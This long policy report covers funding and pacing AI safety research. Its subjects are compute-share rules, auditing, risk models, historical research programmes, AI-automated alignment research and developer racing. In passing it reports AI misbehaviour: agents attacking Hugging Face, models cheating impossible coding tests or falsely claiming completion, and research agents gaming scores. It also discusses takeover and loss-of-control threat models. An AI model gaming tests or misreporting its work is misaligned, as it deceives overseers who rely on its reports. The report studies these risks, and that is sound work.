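In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. A few days later forecasters published tentative ideas for doing so in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. One is to require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for capability research.

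Requiring a quarter of all compute for safety is far stricter than requiring a third of research. Once customers have 70 percent of compute, only 30 percent is left for research, and safety would get five sixths of that. The two rules would give safety at Anthropic about the same amount of money, since a quarter of its compute in 2026 is $7.2 billion to $8.2 billion. But a third of research would leave the company at least $11 billion for capability research, while the minimums would leave it about $1.5 billion.

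The AI Futures Project doesn't think a regulator could tell safety research from capability research. Most projects probably mix the two, and the company knows much more about them than the regulator does. Its proposal would therefore require companies to publish the code and results from the compute they set aside for safety. A company that used this compute for capability research would have to pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do it. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

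Researchers who have to publish might avoid testing their ideas on the company's newest models and code, because the details would leak. Their results would then be less relevant to the systems that matter most. The proposal therefore allows some exceptions, such as code that reveals how a model is built, and lets researchers ask an outside auditor for more. A company could also donate the compute to safety nonprofits. Publishing a safety method that also makes models more capable lets careless developers use it too, and exceptions can't entirely prevent this.

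The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent of compute and rise once the system seemed to work. The starting level is low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capability research. Anthropic uses an estimated 3.6 to 4.4 percent of its compute for safety research, so it would need only slightly more to meet the first minimum, and publishing all the work might be the bigger change.

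Larsen and Dean, whose proposal included the made-up disclosure described earlier, would limit capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety. In their example, capability research falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute. Both figures include a little customer traffic that the company uses as training data.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
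| Customer traffic used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Safety classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't advance capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Safety research grows in this example only because the other uses share the freed compute in proportion to their size. A company could obey the same limit and use all the freed compute to serve customers. The authors roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

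The next table applies each rule to Anthropic's estimated compute in 2026.

| Rule | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|
| None (current estimate) | $1.0–1.4 billion | $16.2–22.5 billion |
| A third of research compute for safety | $5.7–8.0 billion | $11.5–15.9 billion |
| Larsen and Dean's example, after the change | $3.2–3.6 billion | $5.7–6.6 billion |
| AI Futures Project's 70 and 25 percent minimums | $7.2–8.2 billion | $1.4–1.6 billion |

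*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a limit of this kind in a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026. From April 2027, the bill would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research. It would apply to companies that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous year. The authors support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors. Like Larsen and Dean's scheme, the bill restricts capability research without specifying how much should go to safety.

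IFP is more cautious. It would have the government first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to be dangerous, and encourage companies to move resources to customers or safety only if they cross a threshold. It mainly worries that slowing AI also delays economic growth and new medicines. A fixed share takes resources from other work from the first day, even if the danger never appears, while a threshold has little effect until a company crosses it. But a company that has done little safety research by then may not be able to catch up quickly.

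### Amodei's case for more time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argues for giving safety research more time rather than a particular share of the budget (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July convinced him that a more capable group that behaved as badly could do catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

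He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. Today's models do show it, so an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, timing matters to a spending target. Researchers may learn more from $2 billion spent over two years than over one, because each experiment can build on the last.

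His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic has promised to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where laws make this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The later steps matter because a company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors.

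In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for a law, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Anthropic will start by waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) notes that the essay proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, and that Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days absurdly short. Over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

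Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down. This is a good reason for someone other than the companies to set the pace and check that they keep to it, though it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong.

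### How to audit a share

Larsen and Dean describe how a company could report its compute use so that others can check it. The company would log every job, recording who started it, the type of chip, the hours used, and the code and data. It would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and add an estimate for idle chips. Staff and AI systems would sort the jobs into those that advance capability and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

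Each report would also include an estimate of its own error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company had classed as not advancing capability. These projects would be chosen at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked. The authors would eventually like companies to include the totals in their financial disclosures, where a false statement has legal consequences. Lifland argues that almost any attempt to slow AI development needs audited reports like these, even if the rule doesn't mention compute.

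Counting the chip-hours a job uses is fairly easy compared with deciding whether the job is safety work. Suppose a company trains a programming model not to tamper with the tests that grade its work. The training makes the model safer because it cheats less, and more useful because customers can trust its code. An auditor could read all the training code and still not know whether to count the job as safety work.

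Whether work such as instruction training counts as safety research can make a large difference to a company's reported share. A company with $20 billion of research compute and a 6 percent safety share could pass a third by relabelling $5.5 billion of existing projects as safety research, without running any new experiments.

Larsen and Dean, like Anthropic, would count mixed work as capability research. That approach suits a limit on capability research better than a safety minimum. If most good safety research has some commercial use, a company could do a lot of it and get credit for very little, and it might choose projects because they are useless for anything else. But if mixed projects counted as safety, a company could meet the minimum with work it was going to do anyway. The AI Futures Project's publication rule avoids having to choose how to classify mixed work, but only for work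 that companies are willing to publish.

### Who should give up the compute

The model that Gan applied to Anthropic's accounts compares taking safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. It covers an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate programming and ends when it beats top experts at nearly everything. In the model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI.

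At the start, capability research has 50 percent of the compute, safety research 5 percent, and customers 45 percent. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at the pace

dF/dt = φ(F)·(xK)^ε

Here K is the company's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. φ(F) is the productivity of that research, which rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. Gan sets ε to a half, so halving the compute for capability research slows progress by about 29 percent. The company would then finish in 22.1 months instead of 18.

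The chance of catastrophe in any month is

[h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is "state risk", which builds up for as long as models of a given capability are in use, because every month gives them more chances to do harm. The second is "step risk", which comes from each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and raising it by about 0.69 halves both kinds of risk from then on. Slower progress therefore adds months of state risk, but it also gives researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive.

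Gan compares taking compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research, once safety's share has risen to 14.8 percent and the customers' share has fallen to 35.2 percent. Moving one more percentage point from capability research to safety delays the end of the period by 0.11 months. It also lowers the risk 25 percent more than moving a point from customers would, because researchers gain time as well as compute.

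But the delay also makes customers wait longer for the chips used for capability research. The more of those chips they can eventually use, the more they lose by waiting.

| Share of compute that customers get afterwards | Gain in service when the period ends | Risk removed per unit of lost service, customers pay | Risk removed per unit of lost service, research pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
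| 45% | 13% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The loss is smaller if safety compute comes from customers in the first case and from capability research in the second. The losses are equal if customers get 63.5 percent of the compute afterwards, a share Gan calls the funding threshold. At that share, finishing would improve their service by 34 percent.

This is not the 64 percent that came up in connection with Anthropic's accounts, which is capability research's share during the takeoff period.

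The threshold also depends on how quickly the value of additional service diminishes. Gan assumes, without estimating it, that four times the compute is worth twice as much to customers. If it were worth only 1.4 times as much, the safety compute should come from capability research in both cases in the table, and if it were worth 2.8 times as much, it should come from customer service in both. The answer also depends on how much service customers lose. These results allow a loss of 11.5 percent of the service they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth. If they could lose more than about 30 percent, further safety compute should come from capability research whatever happens to the chips later, because customers would have so little service left.

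### Why early spending protects more

At the 11.5 percent limit, the timing of the safety work matters more than who gives up resources for it. The last three rules below all reduce service to customers by the same amount, and none of them delays capability research.

| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for about the first 12 months, then 5% | 52.1% |
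| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

A discovery in the first month reduces the risk in all the months that follow, while one in the seventeenth month helps only at the end. Giving up a tenth of the compute for safety work also takes less away from customers at the start, when the company has only an eighth as much compute as at the end and its models are less useful.

The main version of the model may make early spending look better than it is, because it assumes that researchers learn as much from a given share of compute at the start as at the end, when that share contains eight times as much compute. If researchers learned more from more compute, starting early would have a smaller advantage, but it would still have one because early knowledge protects against more of the risk.

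A fixed share can't take advantage of this, and the AI Futures Project's plan to raise the share from 5 percent to 25 is backwards by Gan's reckoning. The AI Futures Project would start low because regulators would need time to find out whether the rule was producing safety research. It also expects time to be more valuable late in the period, when more capable AI can help with alignment. Gan considered a version in which the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, and safety's share should still fall relative to the customers'. Only a larger rise in productivity could reverse the result.

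### What the risk figures depend on

The fall in the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent is based on assumed risks and is not a forecast. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which supposed that a full-speed takeoff carried that risk and that careful regulation could lower it to about 40 percent. Gan treats the 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and uses it to calculate how productive safety research must be. So Gan assumes from the start that safety research works quite well. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, the best rule paid for by customers would leave a 58 percent chance of catastrophe. If it lowered the risk to 30 percent, the same kind of rule would leave 43 percent.

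Gan also ran the model with a starting risk of 25 percent, which falls to 14 percent. The funding threshold stays the same because it depends on how the two sources compare, not on the overall level of risk. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower could therefore still use the model to decide where safety compute should come from, but not how much to buy.

The same equations can be used to estimate roughly what spending a third of research on safety would achieve. If capability research keeps its 50 percent of compute, safety research gets 25 percent, which leaves 25 percent for customers. They lose about a quarter of their service, more than twice the limit in Gan's main results. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 46 percent, or from 25 to 12 percent if the starting risk is lower. Safety research gets five times as much compute but progresses only about 60 percent faster, because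 Gan assumes diminishing returns.

How research is labelled also matters in Gan's model. Gan tested 13 versions of how safety research might work, and looked for one fixed split of compute that would do reasonably well in all of them. Not knowing which version was true added at most 0.15 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe when safety research didn't advance capability, but up to 5.9 points when it did. Customers lose less when safety research also improves models, so a regulator who knew about this benefit would require more of it. An auditor who could measure capability spillovers might therefore be more useful than a better estimate of how productive safety research is.

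### A share of research compared with a share of GDP

Suppose a rule based on research and a rule based on GDP both produce $10 billion for safety this year. US GDP grew about 6 percent over the past year, before adjusting for inflation. At that rate, the GDP rule would produce $11.2 billion two years from now. If research compute doubled every year, which is much slower than Anthropic's recent growth, the research rule would produce $40 billion that same year.

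The faster growth in safety spending helps if the danger grows with the amount of research, but it is a problem if the field can't train people quickly enough to use the money well. If AI companies lost most of their revenue and cut research to match, the research rule would also shrink their safety budgets, even though people would still be using the models already released. Spending under a GDP rule would hardly change in such a crash.

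A fixed share of company research budgets would also raise far less than Jones's 1 percent of GDP. If OpenAI spends half of its expected $50 billion of compute in 2026 on research, a third of that half is $8.3 billion. Adding a third of Anthropic's research compute brings the total to between $14 billion and $16 billion, or about 0.05 percent of US GDP. Even if both companies used all their research compute for safety, they would spend less than a sixth of Jones's figure. Most of the rest would have to come from taxpayers or other parts of the industry.

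A fixed share of a company's research budget would mainly pay for safety work inside the company, on models that outsiders may not be able to use. It wouldn't fund public bodies that test models or apply the law, unless companies donated compute or a government taxed them. A government that committed a share of GDP to safety could fund those bodies directly, but it might struggle to get access to the newest models.

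Companies can get around both rules by relabelling their work. A company can call capability research safety, or shrink its reported research budget by describing some of it as product development or customer service. A government can also stretch the definition of safety, though it can't redefine GDP to suit itself. Counting all four security programmes in Britain's October 2026 package, for example, would more than triple its safety total. This is easier to catch than relabelling by a company, because anyone can read a government's list of programmes and dispute what belongs on it, while an auditor needs access to the company to question its list.

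## How fast earlier research programmes absorbed money: Manhattan, Apollo and the NIH

AI safety research could not make good use of 1 percent of GDP next year. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each peaked at about 0.4 percent of GDP, after four to six years of growth. Both spent most of their money on plants and hardware. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which mainly pays for researchers, took five years to double its budget to about 0.24 percent of GDP, and many young scientists suffered when the growth stopped.

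Perhaps 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety. More of the money could go on computing, and AI systems now do some of the research, but so far they have succeeded mainly on problems where a computer can score the answer.

### What the three programmes bought

| Programme | Total cost, dollars of the time | Peak share of GDP | Years to the peak | Same share of GDP today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–46 | $2.2 billion | 0.4% | 4 | $130 billion |
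| Apollo, 1960–73 | $19.4 billion | 0.4% | 6 | $130 billion |
| NIH doubling, 1998–2003 | about $105 billion | 0.24% | 5 | $80 billion |

The first two rows use figures from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The NIH total assumes steady growth from $14 billion to $27 billion a year, and the NIH share of GDP is $27 billion divided by a 2003 GDP of about $11.5 trillion.

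The Manhattan Project cost about 15 times its original estimate, which was $148 million for the first three years. The Army built a weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Because nobody knew whether enriched uranium or plutonium would be easier to produce, it paid for both, enriching uranium in Tennessee and producing plutonium in Washington State. Saturn V rockets and the spacecraft they carried accounted for $12.3 billion of Apollo's $19.4 billion.

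Jones's 1 percent of GDP is 2.5 times the peak of either programme, but the $100 billion a year he has also suggested is somewhat below that peak. So the United States has raised sums like the smaller one within a few years, at least when it could spend them on things that contractors knew how to build or could learn to build.

The Congressional Research Service doubts that the Manhattan Project and Apollo are good models for other research. Each had a single goal that anyone could check, and the government was the customer. The service compares them with federal energy research after the 1973 oil embargo, for which funding peaked at 0.1 percent of GDP in 1980. That research had to make energy cheaper, cleaner and more secure, and these goals sometimes conflicted. Private companies also had to want the results. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which backed projects too uncertain for industry,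 closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen.

AI safety looks more like energy research. It has several goals and no agreed test of success, and it depends on a handful of companies choosing to use what researchers find.

### What followed the NIH doubling

The government nearly froze the NIH budget after 2003, and by 2007 it was worth 10.9 percent less than in 2004, adjusted for the rising cost of research. *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2008) examines how scientists responded.

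During the doubling, NIH consistently funded about a quarter of proposals, so the number of awards grew with its budget. From 2003 to 2006 it cut the number of new awards by a fifth, but applications kept rising because scientists who feared losing their laboratories submitted more. By 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for every grant they received. The success rate for research project grants, a slightly different measure, fell from 31 percent in 1998 to 18 percent in 2011.

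Much of the harm fell on young researchers. A growing field hires people both to expand and to replace those who leave, but when growth stops, it hires only replacements. Suppose a field of 10,000 researchers doubles in five years and loses 3 percent of its staff a year. By the end it is hiring about 2,600 people a year, and the next year it needs only 600. The students it attracted while growing are still in training, and thousands of them will find no job in the field when they finish.

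In biomedicine, the number of postdocs (researchers with a doctorate but no permanent post) grew quickly during the boom, and these researchers then competed for fewer grants. NIH's own laboratories cut the number of their lead scientists by 9 percent. Scientists won their first major NIH grant at an average age of 42.9 in 2005, up from 37.3 in the mid-1980s. The doubling neither caused nor reversed that trend.

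Scientific output is harder to judge. American laboratories published more biomedical papers each year, but the number grew no faster than before the doubling, and paper counts are a poor measure of quality. Freeman and Van Reenen think a slower rise in funding might well have achieved more, though they concede that this is hard to show.

The argument for going slowly rests on adjustment costs, the extra expense of growing fast, such as bidding up salaries and hiring people before anyone can supervise them. Economists often assume that these costs rise with the square of the yearly increase. On that assumption, raising a budget by $100 billion in one year costs 100 × 100, or 10,000 units, while raising it by $10 billion a year for ten years costs 10 × (10 × 10), or 1,000. The slower increase has a tenth of the adjustment cost, but it delays most of the research by years.

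NIH also started with a large trained workforce. It still had trouble, even though its budget rose by only about 0.08 percent of GDP over the five years, equivalent to about $27 billion a year today. AI safety may be more exposed to a funding freeze than biomedicine was. NIH funds most American biomedical research, as Berg notes in *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*, and Coefficient Giving has a similar position in AI safety. But Coefficient Giving relies mainly on one couple, who are more likely than Congress to lose most of their money in a stock market crash.

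### How many people work on AI safety

The fullest public count of the AI safety workforce, from September 2025, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents, where two people working half-time count as one. Roughly 620 do technical research and 490 work on policy, governance and advocacy. The count covers staff at organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it, so it leaves out some Chinese groups and many academics who do relevant work under another name. It probably also counts too many people at policy institutes with broader interests.

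The same count has only about 105 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which seems too low. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of safety staff at those three companies and xAI in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 people working on safety full-time out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 percent. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Nobody has defined safety work precisely, so the companies' figures may not be comparable.

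Replacing the 105 with 373 gives a total of about 1,400. The two counts are six months apart and the field is growing, so the number today is probably higher. Technical staff have increased by about 21 percent a year since 2010.

### What $310 billion would buy

One percent of US GDP in 2025 was about $310 billion. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000 in its job advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. With benefits, offices, support staff and a little computing, a researcher might cost $500,000 a year. At that price, $310 billion would pay for 620,000 researchers, about 440 times the present number and 56 times the staff of the four companies in Olson's count. If the field kept growing by 21 percent a year, it would reach that size in 32 years.

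The figure of $500,000 per person may be too low. About 1,000 of the 1,400 people work outside the four companies, and governments and foundations are spending at least $1.0 billion in 2026, or about $1 million for each of those 1,000. At that rate, the $310 billion would still pay for 310,000 researchers.

Spending the money mainly on compute would reduce the number of people needed, but it would still be hard to spend it all quickly. If 90 percent of it, or $279 billion, went on chips, it would rent the equivalent of 5.6 million H100s at the $50,000 a year each that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI. That is nearly 19 times as many as in that deal. The $279 billion is also more than three times what OpenAI and Anthropic together will probably spend on compute in 2026. Nobody could find so many chips within a year without taking them from other users, and the price would rise steeply.

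The remaining $31 billion would pay for 62,000 researchers, still 44 times the present number. If the field instead stayed at 1,400 people and spent everything on compute, each researcher would have about 4,400 chips running all year. To use them, each would have to start a month-long experiment on 1,000 chips about once a week.

### Whether money is what the field lacks

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, told Business Insider that it could raise the funds to become many times larger but that there weren't enough suitable people to hire, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. METR had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year. Barnes still thinks a rational society would put a larger share of AI investment into evaluation, governance and research on the risks.

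Experienced researchers are especially scarce, and newcomers need them as supervisors. Even on the generous assumption that all 1,400 people now in the field could each supervise three beginners, who could each supervise three more after three years, the field would have 5,600 people immediately, 22,400 after three years and 358,000 after nine. It would not pass 620,000 until the twelfth year, however much money it had.

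Access to models is another limit that money alone can't remove. An outside group can rent chips and study models that anyone may download, but it needs the developer's permission to study the internal workings of the most capable models. Anthropic has promised access to outside evaluators, but this would help only a few organisations and cover only one company's models. A government that paid for thousands of outside researchers would still have to negotiate access for them or pass a law requiring it.

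A shortage of ideas seems less pressing, at least for experiments that people already know how to do. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Anthropic and its research fellows, that they have far more exciting directions than people to work on them. But a field can have thousands of worthwhile experiments waiting and still lack an idea that would solve its main problem, which for AI safety is how to control an AI much smarter than people.

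The obvious way to address the shortage of people is to pay more. The four companies employ about 10,600 people who don't work on safety, and many of the engineers among them could. If a tenth of the 10,600 switched, the field would grow by three quarters. Higher pay also attracts students, though they take years to become useful.

But raising pay for new staff usually means raising it for existing staff too. If increasing the cost per researcher from $500,000 to $700,000 attracted 700 more people, the recruits would cost $490 million, and raises for the 1,400 existing researchers would add $280 million. Each extra researcher would then cost $1.1 million, which may still be worth paying if the danger is serious.

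Some hiring also moves expertise without adding to it. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that AI companies are drawing professors and students away from universities, and that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. A company that hires a professor to do safety research may gain a good researcher, but the university loses an independent critic and someone who would have trained future researchers.

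### AI systems as researchers

The strongest reason to think the field could absorb much more money is that AI can now do part of the work. Claude "led" about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*; IT之家 gives more detail). Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of it.

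These figures cover all AI research, with no separate number for safety. Claude helped produce them by investigating how staff did each task, and a separate copy of Claude then rated how automated the task was. Even if the ratings are too generous, that is unlikely to account for all of the growth from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months.

Wen and colleagues tested AI on a safety problem. The problem was to train a strong model using only the flawed labels of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker model, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents, sharing their findings and code, reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour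 for each agent.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another good one failed on programming. When the team tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The team suspects it applied the method badly. The method may also work mainly on the small models and data the agents were given.

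In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then set agents to work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to users trying to bypass a model's safeguards. The agents devised training methods for small models, which a separate program scored on public tests. The methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

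For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing an idea for the same tests. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea within six hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, excluding the chips for training, compared with $150 an hour for the people. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each behaviour. So the study is stronger evidence that cheap trial and error works than that the agents have better judgement. This is still good news for a funder, because money can buy a lot of trial and error.

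At $18,000 each, $310 billion would pay for about 17 million projects like the one with nine agents, but someone would first have to write 17 million safety problems with scores that an agent couldn't cheat. Wen and colleagues put a lot of effort into preventing cheating, and their agents still found shortcuts. On the mathematics problems, for example, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it could do well without solving anything. The researchers expect the main bottleneck will now be designing good tests, which again requires skilled people, who are in short supply.

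### Safety research that is hard to check

Much less is known about how well AI does safety research when there is no score. The two studies above deliberately avoided such work. Another version of the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that its results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. It also didn't test whether the improvements last through a lot of further training on other tasks.

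Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this kind of research could go badly wrong even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people's judgement is unreliable. One such task is deciding what an honesty test on today's model implies about a much more capable one, because nobody can safely check the answer by letting the new model act freely.

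Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that people don't notice. There are already signs of this. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29 percent of cases. People caught those errors because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they wouldn't know the answer to a real safety question in advance.

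Buying more AI research may not help if all of it shares the same flaw. Suppose ten studies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly finding a model safe. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but still one in ten if the same hidden mistake affects them all. Copies of the same AI are likely to make similar mistakes, so a thousand of their studies could make a company much more confident while hardly improving safety.

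Human researchers have also been confidently wrong, sometimes for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, but point out that a company that wrongly decides an advanced AI is safe may not get a second chance. They see two possible remedies, neither of which is ready. One is to train AI on checkable tasks in the hope that good habits carry over, and the other is to break hard judgements into parts that people can check.

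Capability research has less of this problem, since developers can usually measure whether a model has become more capable. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI may therefore speed up capability research more than safety research. They want companies to track the difference, for example by surveying staff in both areas or measuring how much faster they work with AI. If capability research does speed up more, giving safety research a constant share of compute would not be enough for it to keep pace.

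### A sum for next year, and a target for later

These limits are a strong objection to spending $310 billion next year, but a much weaker one to reaching that level eventually. Governments, foundations and Anthropic are together spending roughly $3 billion on AI safety in 2026, with only compute counted for Anthropic. If that total doubled every year, it would reach about $100 billion in 2031 and pass 1 percent of today's GDP in 2033. Governments and foundations have just doubled their spending in a year, so the pace isn't absurd, though it would get much harder to sustain. If the total instead grew 14 percent a year, as the NIH budget did while it was doubling, it would be only $11 billion after ten years.

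The first step would be to find another $3 billion for 2027. It could pay for 500 more people at $500,000 each and leave $2.75 billion to rent about 55,000 chips, less than a fifth of the number Anthropic is getting from xAI. The field would have to grow faster than it has before, but it could probably find reasonable uses for the money.

If spending doubled every year until it reached $330 billion and then stayed there, it would total about $1.7 trillion over the ten years from 2027, half of what Jones's constant 1 percent implies. More than three quarters of it would come in the last four years. If Amodei is right that AI agents could do catastrophic damage within a year, the money from those last four years would come too late to prevent it.

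The best pace therefore depends on when the danger is likely to come. A funder who expects it within three years should accept a lot of waste, as the Army did when it paid for two kinds of bomb fuel at once, while one who expects it in twenty should worry more about repeating NIH's mistakes. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest putting part of each grant into a fund that would support researchers when growth slows. A safety programme could also spend much of its early budget growth on short-term compute rentals, because a funder can stop renting chips without ending anyone's career.

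## Safety spending when developers are racing

Even if the field could use a much larger budget well, competition between AI companies could undo part of the benefit. A company with safer models has less reason to hold them back, so it may speed up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers. In the model, raising safety's share of their compute from 5 to 25 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, while a common limit on speed lowers it to 6 percent with no extra safety research. These figures depend on assumed risks, but the comparison suggests that what safety money pays for and where it comes from matter a great deal.

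### The choice each developer faces

Suppose two developers compete for a market worth $100 billion. Each can develop its next model carefully or fast. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins 80 percent of the time. Careful development is safe, but each fast developer adds some percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The table shows what each developer can expect to earn, in billions of dollars, at three levels of added risk.

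| | 40 points per fast developer | 20 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |
| One fast, one careful | 48 for the fast one, 12 for the other | 64 and 16 | 72 and 18 |
| Both fast | 10 each | 30 each | 40 each |
| What they choose | Both careful | Both fast | Both fast |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0 | 40% | 20% |

At 20 points, a developer with a careful rival earns 64 by going fast and 50 by being careful. With a fast rival, it earns 30 by going fast and 16 by being careful. So both go fast and earn 30 each, although each would earn 50 if both were careful. Jones told Gilson that AI companies face this "classic prisoner's dilemma", and that each may also tell itself it is safer than the others. A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes the label. Whether the label fits depends on the numbers, since at 40 points each developer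 prefers to be careful whatever the other does.

Safety research can therefore backfire. If it halves the danger of fast development from 40 points to 20, the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 40 percent, because both developers now gain by going fast. Halving the danger again lowers that chance, because both are already going as fast as they can.

Research that makes careful development faster has a better effect. In the 20-point case, both developers would choose to be careful if a careful one could beat a fast one more than 37.5 percent of the time, instead of 20 percent. This is the argument for spending money on reducing the safety tax, the extra cost and delay of building AI safely.

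The table covers only the two companies. A developer gains at most $30 billion by going fast against a careful rival. At $10 million per life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. The public therefore loses more than the developer gains if the developer's haste raises the chance of everyone's death by as little as 1 in 113,000. Economists call such a cost to others an externality, and a company that ignores it will spend too little on safety even if it has no competitors.

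### Jensen and colleagues' model of compute prices

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked how the price of compute affects this choice. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. These produce

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

Here p is the model's performance, and s is the odds that its developer doesn't cause a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance of safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how much extra compute helps. θ is the strength of the safety tax. A positive θ means better models are harder to make safe, and a negative θ means they are easier.

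A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. It chooses X_p and X_s to make the following as large as possible:

u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_p + X_s)

The prize is worth 1, σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, d is what a disaster costs the developer, and r is the price of compute.

When the developers are identical, cheaper compute raises safety if θ is below α/β and lowers it if θ is above. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ), which is less than 1 when θ is above α/β. The next table gives the solution for two developers after the price of compute halves. It assumes that the chance of disaster was 19 percent before the price fell and that a developer loses only the prize in a disaster. It also sets α and β to one half, so the threshold for θ is 1.

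| Safety tax, θ | Increase in safety compute | Increase in performance compute | Chance of disaster afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 107% | 17.1% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 122% | 74% | 21.7% |

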